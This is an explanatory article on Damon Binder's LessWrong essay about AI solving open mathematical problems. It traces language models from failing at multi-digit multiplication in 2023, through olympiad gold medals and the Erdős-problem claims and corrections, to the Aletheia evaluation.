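# "Quantifying the mathocalypse": a LessWrong post on how far AI has overtaken people at solving open mathematical problems

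## The post, its author and its claim

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* is an essay by Damon Binder on how quickly artificial intelligence has come to solve open mathematical problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has yet answered. Binder posted it on 2 December 2026, under the username djbinder, on LessWrong, a forum whose members write mostly about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The forum entry links to the article on Binder's own site, defensesindepth.bio. It takes about ten minutes to read. By the next day the post had one comment and a score of 11 from readers' votes, while popular posts on the forum score in the hundreds.

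Binder claims that the most capable AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. His main result is that the past six months brought as much progress as 25 years of research normally would, which Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) repeats. He bases this on a count of 95 solved problems from a ranked list of 300. People working without AI solved only seven of the 95.

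Binder is not a mathematician by profession. According to Coefficient Giving's *Damon Binder*, he has a doctorate in physics from Princeton and studied existential risks at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In September 2022 he joined Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, where he works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. He also thinks about whether AI could enable other dangerous technologies, according to MATS's *Damon Binder*, his profile at a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's description of his research stream, MATS's *Damon Binder (Strategy and Forecasting)*, lists questions such as how fast industrial production would grow once AI matches people at most work, and when advanced nanotechnology would arrive. He leads a wider agenda there on which physical technologies AI enables, in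 what order and how fast. Mathematics is a natural test case for these interests because it needs no laboratories or factories, its results can be counted individually, and a computer can check many of them.

### Open problems, proofs and Lean

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot prove, and most famous open problems are conjectures. One of the two ordinary ways to settle a conjecture is with a proof, which Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) defines as "a rigorous, logical argument for whether a given statement is true or false". For example, it can be proved that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Any odd number is one more than an even number, so the two have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This argument covers every pair of odd numbers, which checking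 pairs one by one could not do because there are infinitely many.

A conjecture can also be settled by a counterexample, a single case in which the statement fails. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that the fifth powers of four positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find the first known exception, which anyone can check with a calculator: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

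The difference matters for judging AI because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by brute search, whereas a general proof needs an argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems (the October release). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Most of the others prove or disprove a universal statement by general argument, so the model did not get most of its results by finding lucky exceptions.

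The systems in question are language models, programs that take a stretch of text and compute how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. A model writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics. In this second stage, it learns to write out long stretches of working before it answers. The procedure doesn't guarantee that each line of a proof follows from the last. A model can produce a false proof as fluently as a true one, and the error may be in one line out of thousands.

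Lean, a programming language and proof checker, addresses that weakness. A person or a model writes the statement and every step of the argument in Lean's notation. A small core program then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) presents combining language models with Lean as a remedy for the models' unreliability. In the simplest version, the model drafts proofs until one passes Lean's check, so nobody has to trust the model.

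Somebody still has to check the formal statement, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless transcription that involves subtraction can therefore turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, or a true one into a false one, without causing an error in Lean. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of its results came with a complete Lean proof, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

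### How Binder opens his case

Binder begins by recalling that a few years ago people mocked AI models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) likewise recalls that ChatGPT "drew laughs" for basic mathematics when it first appeared, because it sometimes got two plus two wrong. By the middle of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were reported to have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best high schoolers in the world.

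Then, in the months before Binder wrote, AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems. "Dozens" is a cautious count, since the October release alone covered 372, though not all of them in full. His last example is the Riemann hypothesis, which he calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. Aaronson (2026) noted the same day, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. No one will read all of it, but Lean verifies the proof, so people need to check only the statement at the top and the definitions it uses.

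Each step in this persuasive sequence measures AI against a different standard. Multiplication follows a set procedure, and pocket calculators have beaten people at it for half a century. An olympiad problem is much harder, but its setters already have a solution, and the human competitors are teenagers. An open problem has no known solution, and AI is competing with all the professionals who have tried it. Readers can use such milestones to see the direction of progress and roughly when it sped up, but not the size of the change. This is partly because only famous problems make the news, and partly because nobody knows how to compare olympiad medals with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on a single scale. Binder tries to measure the change by counting solutions to a fixed list of problems.

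He writes that for mathematicians all this has been "nothing short of a mathocalypse". He links the word to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post of 7 October, the day after the October release. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and his title blends "mathematics" with "apocalypse". *Scientific American* had already used the word "apocalypse" on 10 September, when it gave the web page of *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) the title "Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse". The technology site TechRadar used a variant spelling within the week, in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* (Cawley, 2026).

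Aaronson uses the word "mathocalypse" half-jokingly. He writes that his nine-year-old son taunted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, because a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. He also lists the results he most wants to study, calling them "treasures from Aladdin's cave", and has no patience with the view that AI companies should leave mathematicians' problems alone so as not to spoil the fun. As he tells it, the mathocalypse is a disaster for people's careers and sense of purpose but closer to a windfall for mathematical knowledge.

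Binder adds that most mathematicians have been left shocked and disoriented, and cites Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses that a mathematics blog began to gather two days after the October release. Many of the responses express shock. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found his favourite trick, replacing a geometric object with one from a different field, in the solutions of two problems that he considered as far apart as problems can be. "I am stunned," he wrote. The collection is good evidence that many mathematicians were shaken, but it only includes people who chose to write in during the first few days, so the claim about "most" rests on Binder's impression.

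### What "superhuman" covers

The claim is that frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time, have become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". It concerns only solving problems that somebody has already stated precisely enough for a proof or a counterexample to settle them.

Even within that task, "superhuman" has to refer to how many problems the models solve and how cheaply, because they don't solve most of the problems they are given. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and got results on 372, fewer than one in ten. But no mathematician has ever produced results on hundreds of open problems across most of the subject, and the average result here took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost 100 to 1,000 dollars. This fits the comparison Binder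 goes on to make, which is between AI and the pace of the whole profession before AI took part, not between AI and the best individual on a given problem.

Others have applied the word "superhuman" more broadly. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Jacob Tsimerman using the phrase "robustly superhuman" about research-level mathematics. A month earlier he had stunned colleagues by announcing that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, at the ceremony where he received mathematics' closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. But research-level mathematics includes more than solving problems. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that his hypothesis was very probable and that he had put the search for a proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts"; Aaronson quotes the passage at the head of his November post. A tally of solved problems would leave out Riemann's contribution there, which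 was to pose the question.

The same goes for building a theory, that is, finding the definitions and concepts in which new questions make sense, and for explaining why a theorem is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, takes his motto from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." His subtitle is "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", which makes sense if mathematicians seek understanding but their profession rewards theorems. According to Quanta Magazine, a mathematician's career is measured by the kinds of theorems they can prove, and how many. A machine that is superhuman only at proving theorems would leave much of mathematics untouched, but it would disrupt the work of nearly every hiring committee.

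Binder seems to share the wider view of what mathematics is for. Shortly after the claim, he writes that its aim is "to further our understanding of formal structures". He also distinguishes it from the board game Go, where machines overtook people a decade ago, because mathematics is cumulative and a theorem, once proved, stays proved. That is a good reason to care about solved problems, since later work can build on a theorem whether a person or a machine proved it. But it does not show that understanding grows in step with the number of theorems, and how much readers can infer from Binder's figures about mathematics as a whole depends on how closely the two are linked.

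Earlier in 2026 one could still dispute even the narrow claim. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier argued that the models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", while granting that they produced stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. The proofs of October and November have made that judgement out of date for solving problems. They are much less direct evidence about the rest of a mathematician's job, which Binder's sentence does not cover. Aaronson made nearly the same distinction when he wrote about his wife's loss. He described her as sharing her position with people in mathematics, computer science and physics who "cared about solving crisply-stated problems".

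## 2023: language models that could not multiply

Researchers had measured the failures at multiplication that Binder recalls. His sentence about people mocking AI links to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, May 2023), which tested whether language models can carry out tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. The link is on the words about the models' inability to multiply, and the paper supports only that part of the sentence, since its authors don't mock AI. They call the models' abilities unprecedented, ask why they fail at arithmetic that people can do after learning a few rules, and invite researchers with bigger budgets to extend the tests.

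The researchers used three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house, which sport they love and which car they own. In the third, the model received a list of whole numbers and had to pick the ones with the largest sum without picking any two next to each other. For example, from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the right choice is 3 and 5. A short computer program can solve any of these problems exactly, and the researchers could make them harder gradually.

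Between January and May 2023 they tried the tasks on OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3, Google's FlanT5, and Meta's LLaMA. All are transformers, the type of neural network behind almost every modern language model.

### One multiplication by hand

Multiplying multi-digit numbers is a fairly long procedure. The school method for 347 × 268 is to multiply 347 by each digit of 268, from right to left, carrying the tens from each column into the next.

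| Multiply by | Single-digit products and carries | Partial product |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 × 8 = 56, write 6, carry 5; 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, write 7, carry 3; 3 × 8 + 3 = 27 | 2,776 |
| 60 | 7 × 6 = 42, write 2, carry 4; 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, write 8, carry 2; 3 × 6 + 2 = 20 | 20,820 |
| 200 | 7 × 2 = 14, write 4, carry 1; 4 × 2 + 1 = 9; 3 × 2 = 6 | 69,400 |

Adding the partial products takes two more carries and gives 92,996. A person writes down all these intermediate results. A language model that answers immediately has to produce the leftmost digit first, without having written down any of them.

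Some digits of the answer are much easier to find than others. The last digit, 6, depends only on 7 × 8. The first is easy to guess, since 350 × 270 is 94,500. The hundreds digit depends on six of the nine single-digit products. Three are in its own column (3 × 8, 4 × 6 and 7 × 2) and add up to 62, and the other three produce a carry of 7. The total is 69, so the digit is 9, but anyone who loses track of the carry will get it wrong.

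Dziri and colleagues represent such a calculation as a computation graph. Each value (an input digit, a product, a carry, the answer) is a point in the graph, and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of arrows, or how many steps must be done in sequence. Dividing the number of points by the depth gives what they call average parallelism, which is roughly how many values the solver has to handle at once. They used this to measure difficulty across three very different tasks, and accuracy fell as average parallelism rose. The graph for multiplication grows quickly with the number of digits. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, two four-digit numbers 16, and two five-digit numbers 25.

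### Accuracy by number of digits

ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. *Faith and fate*, a summary by the paper's lead author for the Allen Institute for AI, reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% with four-digit numbers (Dziri, 2023). GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit numbers rose to 92% when the prompt included a few examples with every step written out (a "scratchpad"), but it stayed near zero on the hardest problems.

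To test whether the models had just seen too little multiplication, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products, up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions had the same result. The researchers also kept training long after the scores had levelled off, because some networks suddenly learn a general rule if training goes on long enough. GPT-3 had still not learned one after 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000.

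Another possible cause was that many models split long numbers into uneven chunks. To test this, the researchers trained an older model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million examples with every digit separated, but it still could not do three-digit multiplication. Covering every product up to five digits by five would have taken about nine billion examples. They estimated that training GPT-3 on that many would cost $12 million without written-out working and $700 million with it.

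### Familiar pieces and compounding errors

Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculations instead of following the procedure. They first worked out which digits a shortcut could get right. The last digits of the two factors determine the product's last digit, and the first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. Knowing both last digits removes only about 10% of the uncertainty about the second-to-last digit. The models had learned the easy regularities, and often got the first and last digits right even when the whole answer was wrong. Later tests cited in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) don't fully fit this explanation, because models got the first digit right but missed the last one, which only requires multiplying the factors' last digits.

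The trained model's written working provides more direct evidence. The model did better on test problems whose intermediate calculations had come up often in its training data. On four-digit by two-digit products, which it had not practised in that experiment, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so the steps can't have produced those answers. The researchers think the model may have remembered such products from its original training. They could not look inside OpenAI's models, so they inferred this from the model's behaviour.

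Their other explanation is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, it gets all n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets all the steps right about 90% of the time for ten steps, 37% of the time for 100 steps, and once in 23,000 attempts for 1,000 steps. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% only allows a chain about ten times as long at the same odds, so all 1,000 steps succeed about 37% of the time.

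This assumes that a wrong value stays wrong. For one operation repeated many times, Dziri and colleagues also allow for a probability c, at each step, of getting back to the right value by luck. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁),

and over many steps this ceiling settles at c / (c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, the ceiling is about 1%, so long calculations nearly always fail. With c at 9% it is 90%, no matter how long the chain. They reasonably took c to be tiny, because a random slip seldom lands on the right number. But that is only true of luck, and a model that goes back over its work could have a much larger c.

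A fixed error rate per step can't explain the 2023 scores either. If GPT-4's 59% on three-digit problems came from getting nine independent products right, each product was correct about 94% of the time. At that rate, all 16 products in a four-digit problem should have been correct about 39% of the time, but GPT-4 scored only 4%. Either each step became less reliable as the numbers grew, or GPT-4 wasn't going through the steps at all, which would fit pattern matching better.

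Anand's page about language models' mental arithmetic gives an example of both kinds of failure. The model had to multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234. It correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 12,234 (it should be 1,234), so the result would have been wrong even if every later step had been correct. It then tried again without the steps and wrote 10,989,343,694,778, but the correct product is 10,989,169,755,678. The first five digits and the last two are right, and the seven in between are wrong.

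### Who did the mocking

*ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a post of 30 August on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes coaching GPT-4 through three-digit problems by having it break the numbers apart. With four-digit problems it went "off the rails", finding the intermediate products but failing to add up 16 numbers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was harsher in *Math is hard*, his response on 20 October 2023 to a paper claiming that GPT could solve mathematical problems without a calculator. He wrote that this was true in the sense that he could shoot free throws in the NBA. A 70% success rate would be great for free throws, he wrote, but "for multiplication it sucks". The paper's own model, trained on 50 million arithmetic records, got 85% of five-digit products right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT and 7% for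 GPT-4. Marcus added a column to the paper's results table for a pocket calculator, which would have scored 100% on every task. One reader commented that some AI researchers "need to spend 10-20 years and $100 billion" to find out that language models alone won't lead to human-level AI.

A year later, the jokes were about word problems. On 1 November, a Los Angeles Times (2024) column ran under a headline saying Apple researchers had just proved that AI bots can't think. It asked readers how many kiwis a boy has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. The column congratulated readers who got it right on matching the average grade-school child and beating more than 20 state-of-the-art models. It also quoted Marcus, who thought nobody should be surprised.

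Binder is right that people mocked the models, though he links to the wrong sort of document for it. The jokes and the research shared an argument. Marcus's serious point was that accuracy fell as the numbers grew, which would not happen if a program were following the rules of multiplication, and he concluded that the model was generalising by similarity. Gallagher (2024), in *Faith and Fate*, a blog post named after the study, likewise summed up the study's finding as models often "just" matching patterns. Marcus went further in his forecast. He allowed that some hybrid system might work, but wrote that language models on their own "remain stuck".

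### Reasoning at length, and calling a calculator

Language models soon got better at multiplication. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (October 2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that o1 struggled mainly with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit numbers. Reasoning at length lets a model write down each carry and read it back instead of holding it internally. It also lets the model redo a step and compare the results, which raises the chance of recovery, c, well above luck.

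In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Without long reasoning, the models multiplied very poorly, and none of them got more than about 60% of an answer's digits right, on average, before the first mistake. Scores improved only when the models could reason at length, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per calculation. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit products, so that is about 20 to 130 tokens per product, which isn't excessive for written working with checks. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that the commercial ones used them without showing it, so they treat these scores as upper bounds.

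In practice, a model can run a line of code instead of doing the arithmetic itself, though this took a while to become reliable. Marcus and Davis, in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, found the mathematics of early tool-using chatbots "consistently unreliable" and thought that a fix might require major innovation. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, later tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. It made only occasional mistakes, when it didn't run the code or copied the result wrongly.

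### What was hard about it

None of this explains why a network with billions of adjustable parameters fails to learn what a child learns. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studied the question by training a very small, two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, then one more, but never learned the four in the middle.

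They then trained the same small network on examples that at first included all the intermediate steps, and removed a few steps each round until only the question and the answer were left. The network had to do the missing steps internally, and it reached 100% accuracy. The researchers found that its first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer. The network with ordinary training had never developed such a store. In another experiment, they gave the network the extra training task of predicting the running sum at each digit, and it learned to multiply without seeing any worked steps.

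So the small transformer had the capacity to multiply, but the usual training had settled on a poor solution. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the arrangement of the digits. With a layout that suits the calculation, a model with 321 parameters learns a rule that works for numbers of any length. Similarly, when Kreitner and colleagues encoded each number as a single token built from its binary form, even small language models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This research counts against the pessimistic reading of the 2023 results, that transformers lack something multiplication requires. Dziri and colleagues had themselves noted that a transformer can in principle express all their tasks.

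The compounding-error argument has held up somewhat better. Bie and colleagues, a group at Google, gave seven models 100 addition problems at each length from one to 100 digits. All the models except the one that ran code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. The prompt asked for only the answer, but other wordings did not help much. Many of the errors occurred in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where being off by one creates or loses a carry. For several models, these carrying errors came close to the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, which the group credits to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Other errors were systematic. GPT-5 tended to misalign the digits, but less often when the length was a multiple of three, because it reads digits in groups of three.

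These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations older than those used for the proofs of autumn 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the newest systems can do.

### Is multiplication a fair starting point?

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published in August 2026, tells the story in the same order as Binder, from models that struggled with arithmetic three years earlier, through competitions, to open problems. This order makes sense if multiplication and proof draw on the same ability, and there is a decent case that they do, since both are chains of steps in which one bad step can ruin the result. At the error rates of 2023, a proof of a thousand steps would have been hopeless without correction. To have even a 37% chance of writing the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof with no mistake, and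 without correction, a model would need an error rate of about one line in 17 million, and no model is that accurate. Unlike the models of 2023, systems now find and repair their mistakes, often with Lean's help.

Multiplication shows the same progress. GPT-4's 92% accuracy with written working amounts to about one uncorrected error per 110 single-digit products. At that rate, it would get the product of two nine-digit numbers, which takes 81 single-digit products, right less than half the time. According to Deng, o1 struggled mainly with numbers longer than nine digits. The two tests differed, so the comparison is crude, but it clearly points to improvement.

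Language models' failure at arithmetic in 2023 is weak evidence about how good the same models were at proof. Bie and colleagues' study opens by noting that by 2025 AI systems had won olympiad medals, yet the leading models still could not reliably add two long numbers without code. People learn to add before they can write proofs, but language models evidently don't have to acquire the skills in that order. Calculators are also a poor yardstick because, as Boykis points out, they work in a radically different way, storing digits in binary and running fixed operations on them. Mathematicians also stopped counting such work as mathematics long ago. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote in 2014 that "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore".

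This is another reason not to treat Binder's opening milestones as a measurement. A like-for-like comparison would test both the earlier and the later models on open problems. The improvement would still be enormous, because the models of 2023 solved almost none. Binder's own count is closer to this kind of comparison and does not include arithmetic.

The contrast is fair to the mockers, though, because they treated multiplication as a test of whether a model could reason, and some of them concluded that there were things language models would never do. Either arithmetic and proof depend on the same ability, in which case the models have since acquired a great deal of it, or multiplication was the wrong thing to laugh at. Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that people first said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research.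 Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of the same "neverending shell game", in which sceptics respond to each new result by saying that of course AI can do that, and ask to be woken when it does the next thing.

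## 2025 to early 2026: from olympiad problems to Erdős problems

Language models became good at contest problems in July 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad that month gave high school students six problems to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of them within the same time limits, writing its proofs in ordinary language, and scored 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. The olympiad certified DeepMind's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Thirty-five was the lowest score that earned a gold medal that year, and a few students got full marks.

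A year earlier DeepMind had tried the olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and some of the solutions took up to three days of computing. The 2025 models scored seven points more, and they also read the problems as the students did and finished as quickly.

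The result is much weaker evidence about research. Anyone attempting an olympiad problem knows that it has a short solution, which a talented teenager can find in an hour or two without university mathematics. For example, the problem that both models missed asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The setters already knew the answer, which is 2,112. Someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, whether existing methods are enough, or whether the work will take an afternoon or 30 years.

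The guarantee seems to affect language models too. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who used GPT-5.2 on open problems, found that it made little progress if he told it that nobody knew the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he describes his workaround as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

Still, the medals persuaded some mathematicians to try the models on their own work. One was Ernest Ryu of UCLA, whose story appears in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In October 2025 he took up a question that Yurii Nesterov had raised in 1983. Nesterov had a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, which takes bigger steps downhill if its earlier steps were big, but he could not prove that it always settles at the bottom instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT repeatedly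 gave Ryu false proofs that contained some correct steps. He fed those steps back to it, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days. Ryu said he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution, and many open problems interest a similarly small number of people.

### Ten "solutions" already in print

Most early claims about AI and open problems concerned problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed more than a thousand in papers and letters, and often offered prizes ranging from ten dollars to several thousand. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on erdosproblems.com because he found it hard to remember which ones people had solved. The problems suit language models well. Most are in number theory, combinatorics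 and graph theory, where the models have done best, and they range from curiosities to central questions.

On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that somebody else had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten more problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

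Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his site only means that he personally knows of no paper that solves the problem. He thought the search was impressive enough without being described as something else. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* that Weil said he had misunderstood Sellke's post and deleted his own. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that OpenAI staff who had amplified the claim apologised. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had done.

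A month later OpenAI researchers and outside scientists published a more careful account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025). They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution even though the site said there was none. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. Some were very hard to find. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general result in different vocabulary and never mentions Erdős or his question. The solution to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on problem 848, and people then combined that idea with suggestions from the site's commenters to settle the problem.

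Bubeck and colleagues write that, in practice, "open" on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. So anyone who counts AI's solutions has to check that each problem really was unsolved, which a Lean proof can't show. The risk of missing an earlier solution is greatest for obscure problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not go unnoticed for 60 years, as a solution to problem 1043 could. Binder's count of important problems should therefore be less affected by this error than a count of Erdős problems.

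The site's totals are also easy to misread. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. By August 2026 it listed 1,217, with 652 open and 565 solved. The number solved rose by 145 in about ten months, but the number open fell by only 33 because Bloom kept adding problems. Some of the 145 had been solved before he added them, or were listed as open until someone found an old paper with the solution. Another 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, and some of those changes also came from finding old papers.

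### Aletheia's 700 attempts

People kept making the same mistake as in October. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first time such a model had solved an Erdős problem by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a paper published in 1977. On 4 January 2026 the pair used AI to solve problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, produced a Lean proof. Nobody could find an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the Lean proof largely in ChatGPT's words, calls it the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously.

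Successes like these don't show how often the models fail, but a Google DeepMind team measured that in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research system built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which reads its draft proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and asked outside experts whether the results were new.

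| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 |

Of the 13 answers in the last row, two were complete new solutions and two were new solutions to part of a problem. In four cases Aletheia worked out a solution that people later found in the literature, and in five it identified a published one. The four new results amount to 0.6% of the 700 problems. The verifier was unreliable, since about two thirds of the graded answers it had passed were wrong. It may also have rejected some correct answers, but the team did not have enough experts to check the other 488.

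Accounts of the study give different numbers because the team kept revising them. It once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as experts found earlier papers, and again after publication. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, still gives five new solutions and eight found in the literature, whereas the revised paper of 5 February gives four and nine. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error, and checking whether a result was new took longer than checking whether it was correct.

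Problem 654 is an example of a new result. Erdős asked whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample that takes a few lines. Half the points lie on the vertical axis, at heights that are powers of 3 and their negatives, and half lie on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives. A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 8 and −8 on the horizontal axis, and from every other such pair, so the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 distances. The points on its own axis add fewer than n/2, so the total stays below three quarters of n. By symmetry, the same bound holds for points on the horizontal axis.

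The remaining condition is that no four points lie on a circle. A circle crosses a line at most twice, so four such points would have to be two from each axis. By the intersecting chords theorem, the product of the two heights would then equal the product of the two horizontal positions. Ignoring signs, a power of 3 would equal a power of 2, which is impossible. The argument is correct and rather pretty, but Erdős had elsewhere asked a version in which no three points may lie on a line, and here every point lies on one of two lines. Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong, so Feng and colleagues count the problem as only partly solved.

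They say that none of the four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises for someone who knows the literature. The best is problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, which they call "slightly non-trivial". They conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. In the most striking case, problem 397, Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle both found a simple counterexample before somebody noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

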